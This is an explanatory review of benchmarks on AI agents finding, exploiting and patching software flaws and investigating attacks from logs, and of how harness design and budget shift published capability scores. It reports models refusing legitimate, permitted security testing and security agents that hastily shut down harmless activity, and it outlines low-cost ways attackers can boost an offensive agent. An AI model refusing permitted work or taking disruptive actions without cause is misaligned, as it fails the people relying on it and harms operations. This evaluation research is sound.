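| EnIGMA | 5 of 10 | 5 | $21.06 | $4.21 | 10.8 hours |
| Cybench | 5 of 10 | 3 | $49.34 | $9.87 | 13.5 hours |

All four environments contained a debugger and the same tools for inspecting compiled code, so missing programs don't explain the gap. Lu and Chen suspect the gap comes from how Cybench and EnIGMA shorten the conversation. Both simply cut off old material, so the agent may have to find and analyse the same code again. Cutting the history can also lose the discount that model providers give for text repeated from an earlier request. The study didn't test either explanation separately.

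Lu and Chen also ran every harness with four cost-saving methods, for a total of 200 runs. The logs include 38 runs in which the agent never received a result from running a proof of concept, and all 38 failed. Cybench and EnIGMA had 17 of these runs each, which together made up more than half of the two harnesses' 60 combined failures. OpenCode had none. Some of these agents may have been too far from a solution to produce a candidate, but without one they couldn't learn anything from the checker.

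In 2025, Cybench and EnIGMA did about as well as the general coding harnesses, possibly because GPT-4.1 with a $2 budget mostly solved tasks that took few steps, where a short memory does little harm. A stronger model can benefit from a long investigation if the harness keeps the findings.

Across all 200 runs, agents used 43.1 percent of their tokens to locate and understand code and 17.3 percent to reason about the flaw and how to trigger it, for a total of 60.4 percent. These two activities accounted for 68.7 percent of the weighted causes of failure, with reasoning responsible for the larger share.

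Each request includes earlier parts of the conversation, so the token shares don't measure how much new reading the agents did. The split between reading and reasoning is also uncertain. A script assigned the labels, and the researchers changed many of them after another model reviewed them, which raised reasoning's share from 4.8 to 17.3 percent. The combined share of reading and reasoning hardly changed, so it is more dependable.

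### Four ways to save money

Of the four methods, AgentDiet condenses the conversation, and Revelio scans the code for suspected flaws and ranks them. PAgent reports which parts of the program an input reached, and CodeGraph maps which functions call one another. Each cell below gives the number of tasks solved out of ten and the total cost.

| Harness | No method | AgentDiet | Revelio | PAgent | CodeGraph |
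|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 10, $8.58 | 10, $11.26 | 10, $10.12 | 10, $10.97 | 10, $11.19 |
| Codex | 8, $21.43 | 8, $15.94 | 10, $24.75 | 10, $17.00 | 7, $15.62 |
| EnIGMA | 5, $21.06 | 4, $25.24 | 5, $21.00 | 3, $23.22 | 2, $58.22 |
| Cybench | 5, $49.34 | 4, $28.10 | 2, $26.06 | 6, $15.25 | 4, $42.59 |

No method saved money in every harness without losing successes, and all four made OpenCode more expensive. Of the 160 runs with a method, only 39 (24.4 percent) solved a task more cheaply than the plain harness had. Another 14 solved a task that the plain harness had failed, and 21 failed a task that the plain harness had solved.

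Some methods added work. Revelio cut the cost of Codex's main model by about 39 percent, but its preliminary scan brought the total cost to 15 percent above the original. Its reports of suspected flaws also often described a different flaw or left out a condition that the input had to meet.

The largest saving was on Cybench, where the cost fell from $49.34 to $15.25 with PAgent and the agent succeeded on one more task. PAgent may have contributed little to that saving, because in seven of the ten runs the agent couldn't access its feedback, had no occasion to use it or ignored it. With only one run per task, the study can't separate PAgent's effect from ordinary variation between runs, which could explain much of the saving.

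The comparison of harnesses has the same weakness. OpenCode and Cybench got different results on five tasks, and OpenCode did better on all of them. If the two were equally good, one of them would do better on all five about one time in sixteen. The runs with cost-saving methods make luck less likely, since OpenCode succeeded in all 50 of its runs, Cybench in 21 and EnIGMA in 19. But these runs repeated the same ten tasks, and the gap might differ with another model.

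Costs also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 17 of a second set of 20 tasks for a total of $132.65. That is about $7.80 per solved task, nearly three times as much as on the first ten tasks. OpenCode's $0.86 is therefore a poor estimate of its cost on other software.

Lu and Chen used the second set to test AVRI, which keeps a record of how input travels through the program and which values would make an operation unsafe, so that the agent doesn't have to work this out again. AVRI lowered the total cost by 18.0 percent for Codex and 23.7 percent for OpenCode without reducing success. This result also comes from one run per task, and the researchers were testing their own tool. They didn't remove its parts one by one, so it isn't clear which of them lowered the cost.

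### Finding is harder than patching

Memory errors suit automatic checking because they cause crashes, but many other flaws don't cause them. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used 40 flaws in 25 real systems. Companies and other organisations had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485 for these flaws. One of them let a user of a web service delete somebody else's project. This doesn't cause a crash, so the checker tests whether the project is still in the database.

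Agents had three kinds of task. In Detect, they had to find a flaw without being told what it was and write a program that exploited it. The checker mainly tested whether that program worked on the current version and failed on a repaired one. In Exploit, agents also received the original report of the flaw. In Patch, they had to repair the code so that a prepared attack failed and the system's normal tests still passed. Each agent had up to three attempts per task.

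| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex, o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Custom, GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Custom, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Custom, o3 | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

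The custom harness was based on Cybench's and had only a shell. OpenAI's o3 patched 35 percent of the flaws using this harness and 90 percent using Codex. Zhang, Ji and colleagues suggest that the coding harnesses' tools for reading and editing files help with patches but not with exploits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits this pattern, since it patched more flaws using Claude Code and exploited more using the custom harness.

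Other differences may have contributed. The custom harness allowed 50 calls to the model, each with at most 8,192 input tokens and 8,192 output tokens, so the agent could see only a small part of a large codebase at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also used extended reasoning in the custom harness. Codex's exploit score partly reflects refusals, since o3 refused to continue in 14.1 percent of cases in Codex but only 0.37 percent in the custom harness, probably because the instructions differed.

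The coding harness was also much cheaper for patching. If the costs in the paper are totals for all 40 flaws, as they appear to be, o3 cost an estimated $1.25 per successful patch in Codex and about $21 in the custom harness.

These models date from 2025, but newer ones are also better at patching flaws than finding them. In CyberGym-E2E, Claude Opus 4.5 repaired 82.3 percent of flaws when given an input that caused the crash. When it had to find a flaw itself, it completed the whole process in only 19.2 percent of tasks, partly because more than half of its runs hit the $10 spending limit. On a larger set of tasks, GPT-5.4 in Codex later scored 87.1 percent when given the input and 65.9 percent on the whole process.

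Shi and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two general coding harnesses. It completed the whole process in 10.6 percent of tasks in Claude Code and 5.4 percent in OpenHands. The researchers attribute the difference partly to OpenHands reading entire files. The gap was proportionally much smaller when the agent received a crash report, with 77.4 percent in Claude Code and 68.9 percent in OpenHands. The report tells the agent roughly where to look, so good searching matters less.

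### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test of both finding and patching flaws was a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on open-source C and Java projects in which the organisers had planted flaws. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent of those planted, or 80 percent of those found). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for such flaws. A patch took 45 minutes on average.

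The competition's harnesses were far more elaborate than a model with a shell. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe in *SoK* how most teams combined language models with fuzzing, an older technique that runs a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to find crashes. The models wrote scripts that generated promising inputs for the fuzzer, and most teams also had the models look for flaws directly. Even a model's failed attempt could give the fuzzer a useful starting point.

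Teams earned up to six points for a patch and up to two for proving a flaw, and inaccurate submissions lowered their score. The organisers tested each patch against the crashing inputs from all seven teams, so a patch that blocked only one input was less likely to pass.

Team Atlanta, the winner, ran several independent methods for finding flaws and eight patching agents. Trail of Bits came second without using the most expensive reasoning models. Its engineers broke the work into small, well-defined steps and used models only where conventional tools fell short. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing, and scored second-highest for finding flaws but second-lowest for patching them. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the teams all differed in their models, methods and engineering.

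DARPA gives the cost as about $152 per task. In the slides for *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney defines this as the cost of each success, which could be a proof of a flaw, a patch, a judgement on whether a warning was genuine, or a bundle linking these. Carney puts total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 for language models.

These figures are hard to reconcile. At $152 each, $359,000 would pay for about 2,360 successes, or nearly 340 per team, which is implausibly many for 63 planted flaws. The $82,000 spent on models would pay for about 540, so the $152 figure may leave out computing. If it does, each success cost about $665. The whole bill comes to about $8,350 for each of the 43 patched flaws, although that includes several teams' work on the same flaws.

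After the final, DARPA offered the teams further prizes for applying their systems to important software, and by the following March they had found 83 more vulnerabilities, according to the news site Cybersecurity Dive.

### Purpose-built or general

Cloudflare, which built a specialised harness for its own code, makes the most detailed recent argument for one in *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026). It argues that a general coding agent follows one idea at a time, fills its context window after reading a small part of a large codebase, and then loses information when the harness condenses the conversation. Searching a whole company's software takes hundreds of separate investigations, and their results must carry over from one run to the next.

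Cloudflare began with about 450 lines of instructions for auditing a single codebase. Runs that followed them found real flaws, but each run found only about half of the flaws that several runs found together, and tended to find the simpler ones. If a run crashed, its work was lost. Runs also couldn't trace a flaw from one codebase into another that depended on it.

The company then turned each part of the instructions into a separate agent and stored the results in a database. Some agents map the software, others look for particular kinds of flaw, and a third group tries to disprove each finding. A second system, which uses a different model, removes duplicates and judges what remains. Within about six weeks, the harness could cover 128 codebases.

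Cloudflare sells security services and benefits from a reputation for good engineering, but it also depends on the harness to protect its own software. Its account is credible as a description of problems engineers met in practice. It is weaker evidence that general harnesses can't do the job, because it doesn't compare one with Cloudflare's harness on the same code, with the same model and budget. Running the original instructions repeatedly and merging the results with a simple program might have closed part of the gap between the two.

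General harnesses have done well on narrower tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 65.9 percent in CyberGym-E2E using ordinary Codex, with at most $10 and 90 minutes per task. Only 22.2 percent of tasks ended with a patch that also stopped the crash from the recorded flaw, so many of the successes probably involved other flaws in the same programs. The tests used old versions of the software, so some of those other flaws may since have become known.

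Wang and colleagues had already run OpenHands on current versions of 431 projects in 2025. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed 22 separate, previously unknown flaws by hand. GPT-4.1 added three more. The researchers had no harness to sell, but as CyberGym's creators they had an interest in showing that its scores predict success on real software. Google's service already tests these projects, so they came with programs ready to accept input and sanitizers to detect crashes. Cloudflare's agents do much of that kind of preparation themselves.

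Cloudflare's own advice allows for both approaches. The company recommends starting with written instructions in an ordinary development environment and building each further stage only when its absence slows the work.

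## Tests on investigating attacks from logs

Besides patching flaws, defenders have to work out what an attacker has already done. Most of the evidence is in logs, the records that computers keep of logins, running programs, emails and network connections. In a large organisation, analysts in a security operations centre search these records. An agent that helps them needs different tools from one that attacks.

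### The defender's tools

The main tool is log search. Many organisations use Splunk, a program that stores logs and has its own query language. The agent first finds out which kinds of record exist and what their fields are called. It then writes a query and reads individual events. A query that is too broad can return thousands of harmless events, which fill the context window and make the relevant one hard to find. A query with the wrong field name may return no events, and the agent may conclude that the activity it was looking for didn't happen.

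The agent can also consult outside services. VirusTotal reports whether antivirus programs recognise a file, WHOIS records show who registered a domain, and a web search may turn up an account of a similar attack. Some of these services charge for each call. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, priced a web search at half a cent, a preview of a domain's registration history at 2.58 cents, and the full history at $1.29, more than half of the $2.10 they usually allowed for an attempt. They limited agents to five web searches and three calls each to VirusTotal and the registration-history service per question. They treated log searches as free, leaving out the cost of running Splunk and storing the data.

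### One harness for attack and defence

Kassianik and colleagues ran many models in the same simple loop, built with Inspect, on an offensive and a defensive test. The offensive test was a 39-puzzle version of Cybench, where agents had a shell and Python. The defensive test was BOTS v1 (Boss of the SOC), a public Splunk competition from 2017. Players investigate a defaced website and a ransomware attack at a fictional company, and answer 31 questions worth a total of 10,300 points. For BOTS, the researchers added log-search tools and outside services. Agents tried every task three times and did not know how much money they could spend.

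The researchers changed only the tools in the harness, but the tests also have different rules. On BOTS, a wrong answer reveals a hint, which lowers the points for a later correct answer. For 23 of the 31 questions, agents also received the answers to earlier questions that the new one depends on. The study therefore compares two kinds of work and can't show how much any defensive tool contributes.

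| Model | Cybench success | Cybench attempts refused | BOTS score | BOTS tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 of 117 | 81.0% | 1,481 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 86.4% | 0 of 117 | 73.0% | 4,450 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 of 117 | 83.7% | 1,867 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 5 of 117 | 93.9% | 603 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 of 117 | 92.1% | 1,567 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 43.9% | 0 of 114 | 77.8% | 3,363 |
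| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 of 117 | 91.4% | 1,357 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 117 of 117 | 88.4% | 309 |

All these runs had a limit of $2.10 per attempt, except DeepSeek V4-Pro's on Cybench, which had $0.75.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest BOTS score and made only 603 tool calls, or six to seven per attempt. DeepSeek V4-Flash made over seven times as many calls and scored 21 points lower. These counts are weak evidence for Kassianik and colleagues' conclusion that defence depends more on disciplined tool use than on the size of the budget, though the conclusion may be right. An agent that can't find the answer keeps searching, so a high count may be a result of failure rather than its cause. Claude Fable 5 also made about half as many calls as Opus but scored slightly lower, so fewer calls didn't always go with a higher score.

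The study's costs per solved puzzle are probably too high. Kassianik and colleagues report $1.16 for GPT-5.5, $1.45 for DeepSeek V4-Flash and $3.18 for Opus. They seem to have divided the cost of all three rounds of attempts by the average number of puzzles solved in one round. The Opus run cost $94.58, but one round of 39 attempts at no more than $2.10 each would cost at most about $82, so the total must cover all three rounds. Dividing by the successes from all three rounds instead gives about $0.39, $0.48 and $1.06, which leaves the models in the same order.

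### What a bigger budget bought

DeepSeek V4-Flash shows the clearest difference between the two tests, as a higher spending limit helped it more on Cybench than on BOTS. Raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt increased its Cybench success rate from 76.1 to 86.4 percent, while raising it from $2.10 to $4.20 increased its BOTS score only from 73.0 to 73.9 percent.

Kassianik and colleagues obtained these two results in different ways. For Cybench, they took the finished $2.10 run and counted an attempt as failed if it had spent more than $0.80. This shortcut is reasonable because the agent didn't know its limit and would presumably have acted the same way under a lower one. For BOTS, they ran the whole test twice. The 95 percent interval for the difference between the runs is −4.9 to +6.9 points, so the results don't rule out a moderate gain.

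Doubling the spending limit also didn't make the agent spend more. The run with the higher limit cost $39.29 in total, and the one with the lower limit cost $43.50. The spending limit rarely ended an attempt in either run. A separate limit of 250 messages, which a larger budget would not change, ended 14 of the 93 attempts in the run with the higher spending limit and eight in the other.

A fairer comparison applies the $0.80 limit to finished runs on both tests. Kassianik and colleagues did this for four models, using an earlier Cybench run for Opus:

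| Model | Cybench at $0.80 | Gain with full budget | BOTS at $0.80 | Gain with full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | +18.8 | 91.3% | +2.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 76.1% | +10.3 | 73.0% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | +2.6 | 74.1% | +6.9 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 43.9% | 0.0 | 73.8% | +4.0 |

Only the first two models fit the contrast. GPT-5.5 gained more from extra money on BOTS than on Cybench, and DeepSeek V4-Pro could not have gained on Cybench because its limit there was already below $0.80. Some of the pattern also comes from how close models already were to a perfect score, as Opus was on BOTS and GPT-5.5 was on Cybench. DeepSeek V4-Flash is the best evidence for a real difference, because it had plenty of room to improve on both tests but improved on only one.

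Kassianik and colleagues suggest that extra money on Cybench pays for new attempts after a false start, while on BOTS it often pays for more searches after the agent has missed the important field. This is plausible for DeepSeek V4-Flash but doesn't describe all four models.

### Answering without the logs

BOTS v1 has been public for years, so models may have seen its answers in training. To check, Kassianik and colleagues gave six models the questions without any tools. In one version, the models also received the answers to earlier questions, as they do in the normal test.

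| Model | All tools | No tools, earlier answers given | No tools, question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 74.8% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 77.2% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 62.1% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 39.3% | 18.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 19.9% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 18.9% | 13.1% |

Three models earned at least half of the points without seeing any log entries. Some of those answers may have been good guesses, but guessing probably doesn't account for half of the points. Opus's score of 93.9 percent therefore doesn't measure how well it investigates. With the same earlier answers, tools added 19 points to its score and 68 to Claude Fable 5's. The larger gain doesn't prove that Fable investigates better, because a model might also score low without tools if it declines to answer without evidence. Each model took the test without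 tools only once.

Memory could also help explain the other results. A model that already knows an answer needs few searches to confirm it, which would keep Opus's tool calls low. Such a model also spends little, so a larger budget would make no difference. The researchers did not report this control for either DeepSeek model, although DeepSeek V4-Flash provides the main evidence that budget matters less in defence. They also did not report it for Cybench, whose puzzles are public too.

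### Refusals counted as failures

The offensive ranking has a different problem, because the researchers counted refusals as failures. The harness ended each attempt at the first refusal it detected. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 Cybench attempts before using any tool, so its score of zero reflects its provider's safety rules, not its skill. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 attempts and succeeded in the other 11. Terra, a smaller related model, succeeded in 77 of the 78 attempts it didn't refuse.

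Leaving out the refusals would distort the ranking in the other direction. On Cybench, the researchers counted a refusal only if the attempt failed, so removing refusals removes only failures. Hard puzzles also take more rounds, and each round is another chance to trigger a safety filter. Sol's true ability on these puzzles is probably between 9 and 100 percent, a range too wide to be very informative. But a company choosing a model to test its own systems can't use one that refuses the work, so for that purpose the score that includes refusals is the relevant one.

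The researchers tested the three GPT-5.6 models again after OpenAI had verified their account. Sol's success rate on Cybench rose from 9.4 to 87.2 percent and Terra's from 65.8 to 85.5 percent, while Luna's fell from 79.5 to 72.6 percent. On BOTS, all three scores fell by 12 to 14 points. Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute these changes to the verification alone, because OpenAI may have changed other things between the runs. The drops on BOTS are about as large as the gap between Opus and GPT-5.5, so the models might have ranked differently if they had been tested in another month.

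### Whether other defensive tests agree

In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) simulated eight attacks on a fictional company and had agents investigate them by querying a database of 57 log tables. An agent scores 1 for the right answer. A wrong answer gets partial credit if it contains an earlier finding on the way to the solution, with 0.4 for the last such step, 0.16 for the one before, and so on. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606.

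The results on budgets are mixed. Rewards rose steeply as the limit increased from 5 to 15 rounds, then mostly levelled off. But allowing up to three tries per question raised GPT-4o's reward from 0.354 to 0.563 and roughly doubled the cost, from $0.24 to $0.49. Extra spending can therefore help a defender considerably, but the harness used the grader's score to decide whether to try again, and no such score is available in real investigations or penetration tests.

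Wu and colleagues also measured the effect of irrelevant records. Using the same query tool each time, GPT-4o scored 0.260 with both raw logs and the alerts that security software had generated, 0.213 with only the raw logs, and 0.459 with only the alerts. Removing the raw logs helped partly because the researchers had written the questions from the alert tables, but the gain also shows how much irrelevant records can hurt an agent that has to search through them.

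*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about harnesses. Its benchmark, SIABench, has 25 incidents with 229 questions, which agents investigate by running forensic programs on captured network traffic, memory contents and suspicious files. The researchers removed three features of their harness, one at a time. The table shows the change in percentage points that each feature made, as a range from the lowest to the highest change across four categories of incident.

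| Feature | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Handling one question at a time | +15 to +24 | +11 to +15 |
| Summarising tool output | +15 to +35 | −1 to +11 |
| Reasoning before each action | +15 to +28 | No significant change |

Without summaries, GPT-4o ran out of context in 11 of the 25 incidents, while GPT-5, whose context window is about three times as large, never did. GPT-5 still did better with summaries of network traffic and memory contents, which produce very long outputs. As in the offensive experiments, the newer model depended less on most of the harness, though it still performed better when it handled one question at a time.

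The best model on SIABench, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered about 82 percent of the questions correctly but got every question right in only eight incidents. Memorised answers probably don't explain much of the scores, since GPT-5 correctly answered 17 of 20 questions on four exercises published after its training data ended.

Agents do much worse when nobody asks them a specific question. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave agents 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and told them to find the malicious events without hints. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of five models, correctly flagged an average of 3.8 percent of the malicious events. It found at least half of the events for 5 of 13 types of attacker goal, while the other four models did not reach that level for any type.

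Kumar runs Simbian, which sells automated security operations. Simbian gives a higher figure of 46 percent for the same model, averaged over the types of goal instead of over all events, and argues that models need a sophisticated harness for defence. According to SecurityBrief, the company claims 95 percent accuracy for its own product at customers' sites. It may have a good harness, but a score from customers' sites can't be compared with one from the benchmark, and the company has not shown how the same model performs on the same logs with and without its harness. Simbian's benchmark results do support the idea that spending more on defence brings small returns. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models* reported that Opus 4.6 found three times as many events as Gemini 3 Flash, at 100 times the cost.

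In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models copies of disks from ten compromised machines and found a similar weakness. The agents reliably found problems that security software had already flagged, but often missed traces that had set off no alert. They were also worse at planning a complete repair than at detecting the damage. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, averaging 72.4 percent, but no model fully detected and repaired the damage on any machine. All the models ran in OpenCode, so the test doesn't compare harnesses.

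### How far BOTS v1 can support a general claim

One old public dataset can't support a general claim that defence gains less than offence from larger budgets. BOTS v1 contains two investigations at one company, and several models can answer many of its questions from memory. With only 31 questions, the 95 percent interval for GPT-5.5's score is wide, from 64 to 96 percent. Kassianik and colleagues accept much of this, and use their result to argue about how to design tests, not about whether agents are ready for real security operations.

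BOTS leaves out some defensive work, such as patching, where the choice of harness greatly changed success rates. It also leaves out deciding when to act. *Frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026) describes agents that spotted real threats but also shut down harmless activity. One model had a false-positive rate of 82 percent, compared with 45 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which investigated for longer before it acted. A hasty answer on BOTS loses a few points, but a hasty action in a company could cut off a working server.

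The other benchmarks better support the narrower claim that agents are much better at following up a specific question or alert than at finding an attack nobody has pointed out. In Jajodia and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 correctly classified 98 of 100 alerts as real or false, whereas the best model in the open-ended search missed over 96 percent of the malicious events. These tests used different models, logs and harnesses, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but SecRespond found the same pattern within a single test. BOTS is closer to the easier task because it gives agents specific questions and often the earlier findings.

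Kassianik and colleagues suggest extending their study to the second and third versions of BOTS, which have 51 and 58 questions and cover larger networks and cloud services. That would enlarge the small sample, but those datasets are public too. Logs from a new, unpublished incident would be a better test, especially if researchers ran the same models on them at several budgets and removed the outside look-ups one at a time.

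## How harness and budget alter a published capability score

Companies that release AI models and government institutes that review them often publish scores for the models' hacking skill. Each score comes from one model running in one harness on one budget, and changing any of these can change the result. This matters most when a low score reassures people, because an attacker with the same model can use a better harness and a larger budget, and perhaps succeed at tasks the evaluators recorded as failures.

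The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a model's results on 50 challenges from the security company Irregular and calls the score "a property of the harness as much as of the model". The developers used a harness that nobody had tuned for security, and they note that a stronger one could raise the score materially.

### How a set-up can hide a model's ability

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, describes an extreme case. A multiple-choice test called SecEval limited each answer to five tokens, but the service running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted no limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests returned errors. The scoring program searched the error messages for the letters A to D and occasionally found the right one, so the model scored 0.3 percent. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4 percent.

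Anyone would question a score of 0.3 percent, but less extreme errors are harder to notice. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness on 169 programming tasks, with room for only 20,480 tokens of conversation. The first sent the model the full conversation. The second shortened old tool results and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The first completely solved 43 tasks (25 percent), and the second solved 72 (43 percent). Someone who tested only the first configuration would have had no reason to suspect that the model could do much better. With a large context window, the two configurations did about equally well on two of three benchmarks.

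The way a harness is connected to a benchmark can also affect the score. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which one harness scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection and 73.4 percent with a complete one.

### Improving an agent without a stronger model

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how far an attacker could improve an agent without a better model or outside help. They argue that hacking suits this kind of improvement because break-ins can be lucrative and it is usually clear when one has worked. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters that is weak by current standards, in an existing harness for security puzzles. They tested five changes:

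| Change | When the extra computing happens | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | During the attack | Success rose from one attempt to ten, by less each time |
| More rounds per attempt | During the attack | Success rose between 10 and 30 rounds, though the agent often repeated one command |
| Revised instructions after a failure | During the attack | More successes than with the same number of plain retries |
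| Training on the agent's own successes | Before the attack | 33 successful runs were enough to help on new puzzles, but longer training made attempts too alike |
| Revised workflow | Before the attack | The model found a better workflow than the original, with very uneven results along the way |

The best of these changes raised the success rate on 36 InterCode-CTF puzzles from 58 percent to at least 81 percent, a relative gain of more than 40 percent. This used eight hours of computing on an H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, and cost less than $36.

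The two rates follow different counting rules, however. The 58 percent is the average for a single attempt, whereas the highest rates count a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, so part of the gain comes from retrying. Wei and colleagues include retries deliberately because real attackers can retry too, which is reasonable for an estimate of risk. But the gain doesn't mean that the agent became 40 percent better at solving a puzzle on a given attempt.

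To estimate the effect of retries, Wei and colleagues usually made 12 attempts per puzzle. If c of n attempts succeed, their estimate for k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all failures. With three successes in 12, the estimate for five attempts is 1 − 126/792, or 0.84. Putting the observed rate of 0.25 into the simpler formula for pass@k would give 0.76, because that formula tends to underestimate when p itself comes from a small sample.

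The success rate often follows a curve of the form exp(ak^−b), where k is the number of attempts, a is negative and b is positive. (The paper gives b as negative too, but success would then fall as attempts increased.) The curve rises towards 100 percent, and each extra attempt eventually adds less than the one before.

Retries also require a target the attacker can reset or copy, such as a program file on their own computer. For targets that can't be reset, such as a login page that locks accounts, Wei and colleagues measured only single-attempt success, and a small budget improved results much less. Training and workflow changes can still help there, but they require more computing and a set of practice puzzles.

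The exact gain is unlikely to carry over to current models, which have less room to improve on these easy puzzles. There are also only 36 puzzles, so each one changes the score by almost three percentage points. The finding that several inexpensive changes helped is more likely to hold up, and a test with one fixed agent would have missed it.

### What happens when only the harness changes

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three widely used coding harnesses. Each combination got one attempt at each of 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line work.

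| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus: solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

In a study of coding agents that did not test hacking, success for the same model differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, while tokens per solved task differed about 40-fold. Six of the 50 tasks were in a category for security, forensics and recovery. On those, agents succeeded only once or twice per harness, or in 8 to 17 percent of attempts.

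The 40-fold figure is probably too high. Goose's total averages about 750 tokens per round with Qwen. Agents usually resend thousands of tokens in every round, so Goose's counter may have left out most of the repeated text. Vats and Golev accept that differences in counting may contribute to the ratio, but they consider it robust because all three harnesses report totals. Those totals are comparable only if they count the same kinds of tokens. The success rates are also slightly uncertain, because the paper's breakdown of failures implies that the largest gap is ten points, not eight.

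Liu and Han add a control that most such comparisons lack, which is to run the same harness again. They tested seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. These are results for three of the models on the 45 hardest tasks, with repeated runs listed separately:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15 and 13 | 11 and 10 | 11 and 11 |
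| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21 and 20 | 24 and 23 | 27 and 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37 and 36 | 38 |

No harness led consistently across the seven models. The minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent, did best with Qwen and worst with DeepSeek, and the choice of harness hardly mattered for Opus. Switching harnesses changed the outcome of about 13 percent of the hard tasks, the same share as rerunning them with the same harness. With some models, the most expensive harness cost less than 10 percent more than the cheapest, but with another it cost three to four times as much. Liu and Han priced new and repeated text separately, so these figures are a better guide to spending than raw token counts.

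Other comparisons found much larger effects on success. *Pairing Matters* (2026) tested 18 combinations of lightweight coding harnesses and models, and the choice of harness changed the same model's success rate by up to 44 percentage points. In the small CyberGym comparison described earlier, one model solved all ten tasks in OpenCode and five in each of two older research harnesses.

These results are compatible if harnesses matter most when they lose information or stop an agent too early. Liu and Han compared three established products. Two condense long conversations automatically, and the third kept the whole conversation until it no longer fitted. The two research harnesses on CyberGym cut off old material. A security agent's score in a mature general harness may therefore be close to its score in another mature harness, but its score in an old or tightly limited one may be far too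 low.

### What a larger budget changes

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the institute and Irregular each reran part of their private security tests with far larger limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 rounds. Both condensed the conversation so that agents could keep working. Agents solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

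Such runs cost less than one might expect from their token counts. AISI's runs averaged about $10 each, and all cost less than $60. Irregular's ranged from an average of under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. Evaluations become expensive when these runs are repeated over many tasks.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect of the token budget as a time horizon, the length of task that a model has an 80 percent chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the leading models on AISI's security puzzles, raising the limit from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon from about two hours to 14. The trend over the past year was also about 60 percent steeper with the larger limit, so published claims about how fast hacking skill is growing depend on the budget too.

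A fixed token limit affects long tasks most, because the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a person would need. No model completed AISI's 20-hour company network with fewer than 30 million tokens. A larger limit doesn't help every model, though. In the joint exercise, doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes for a weaker model.

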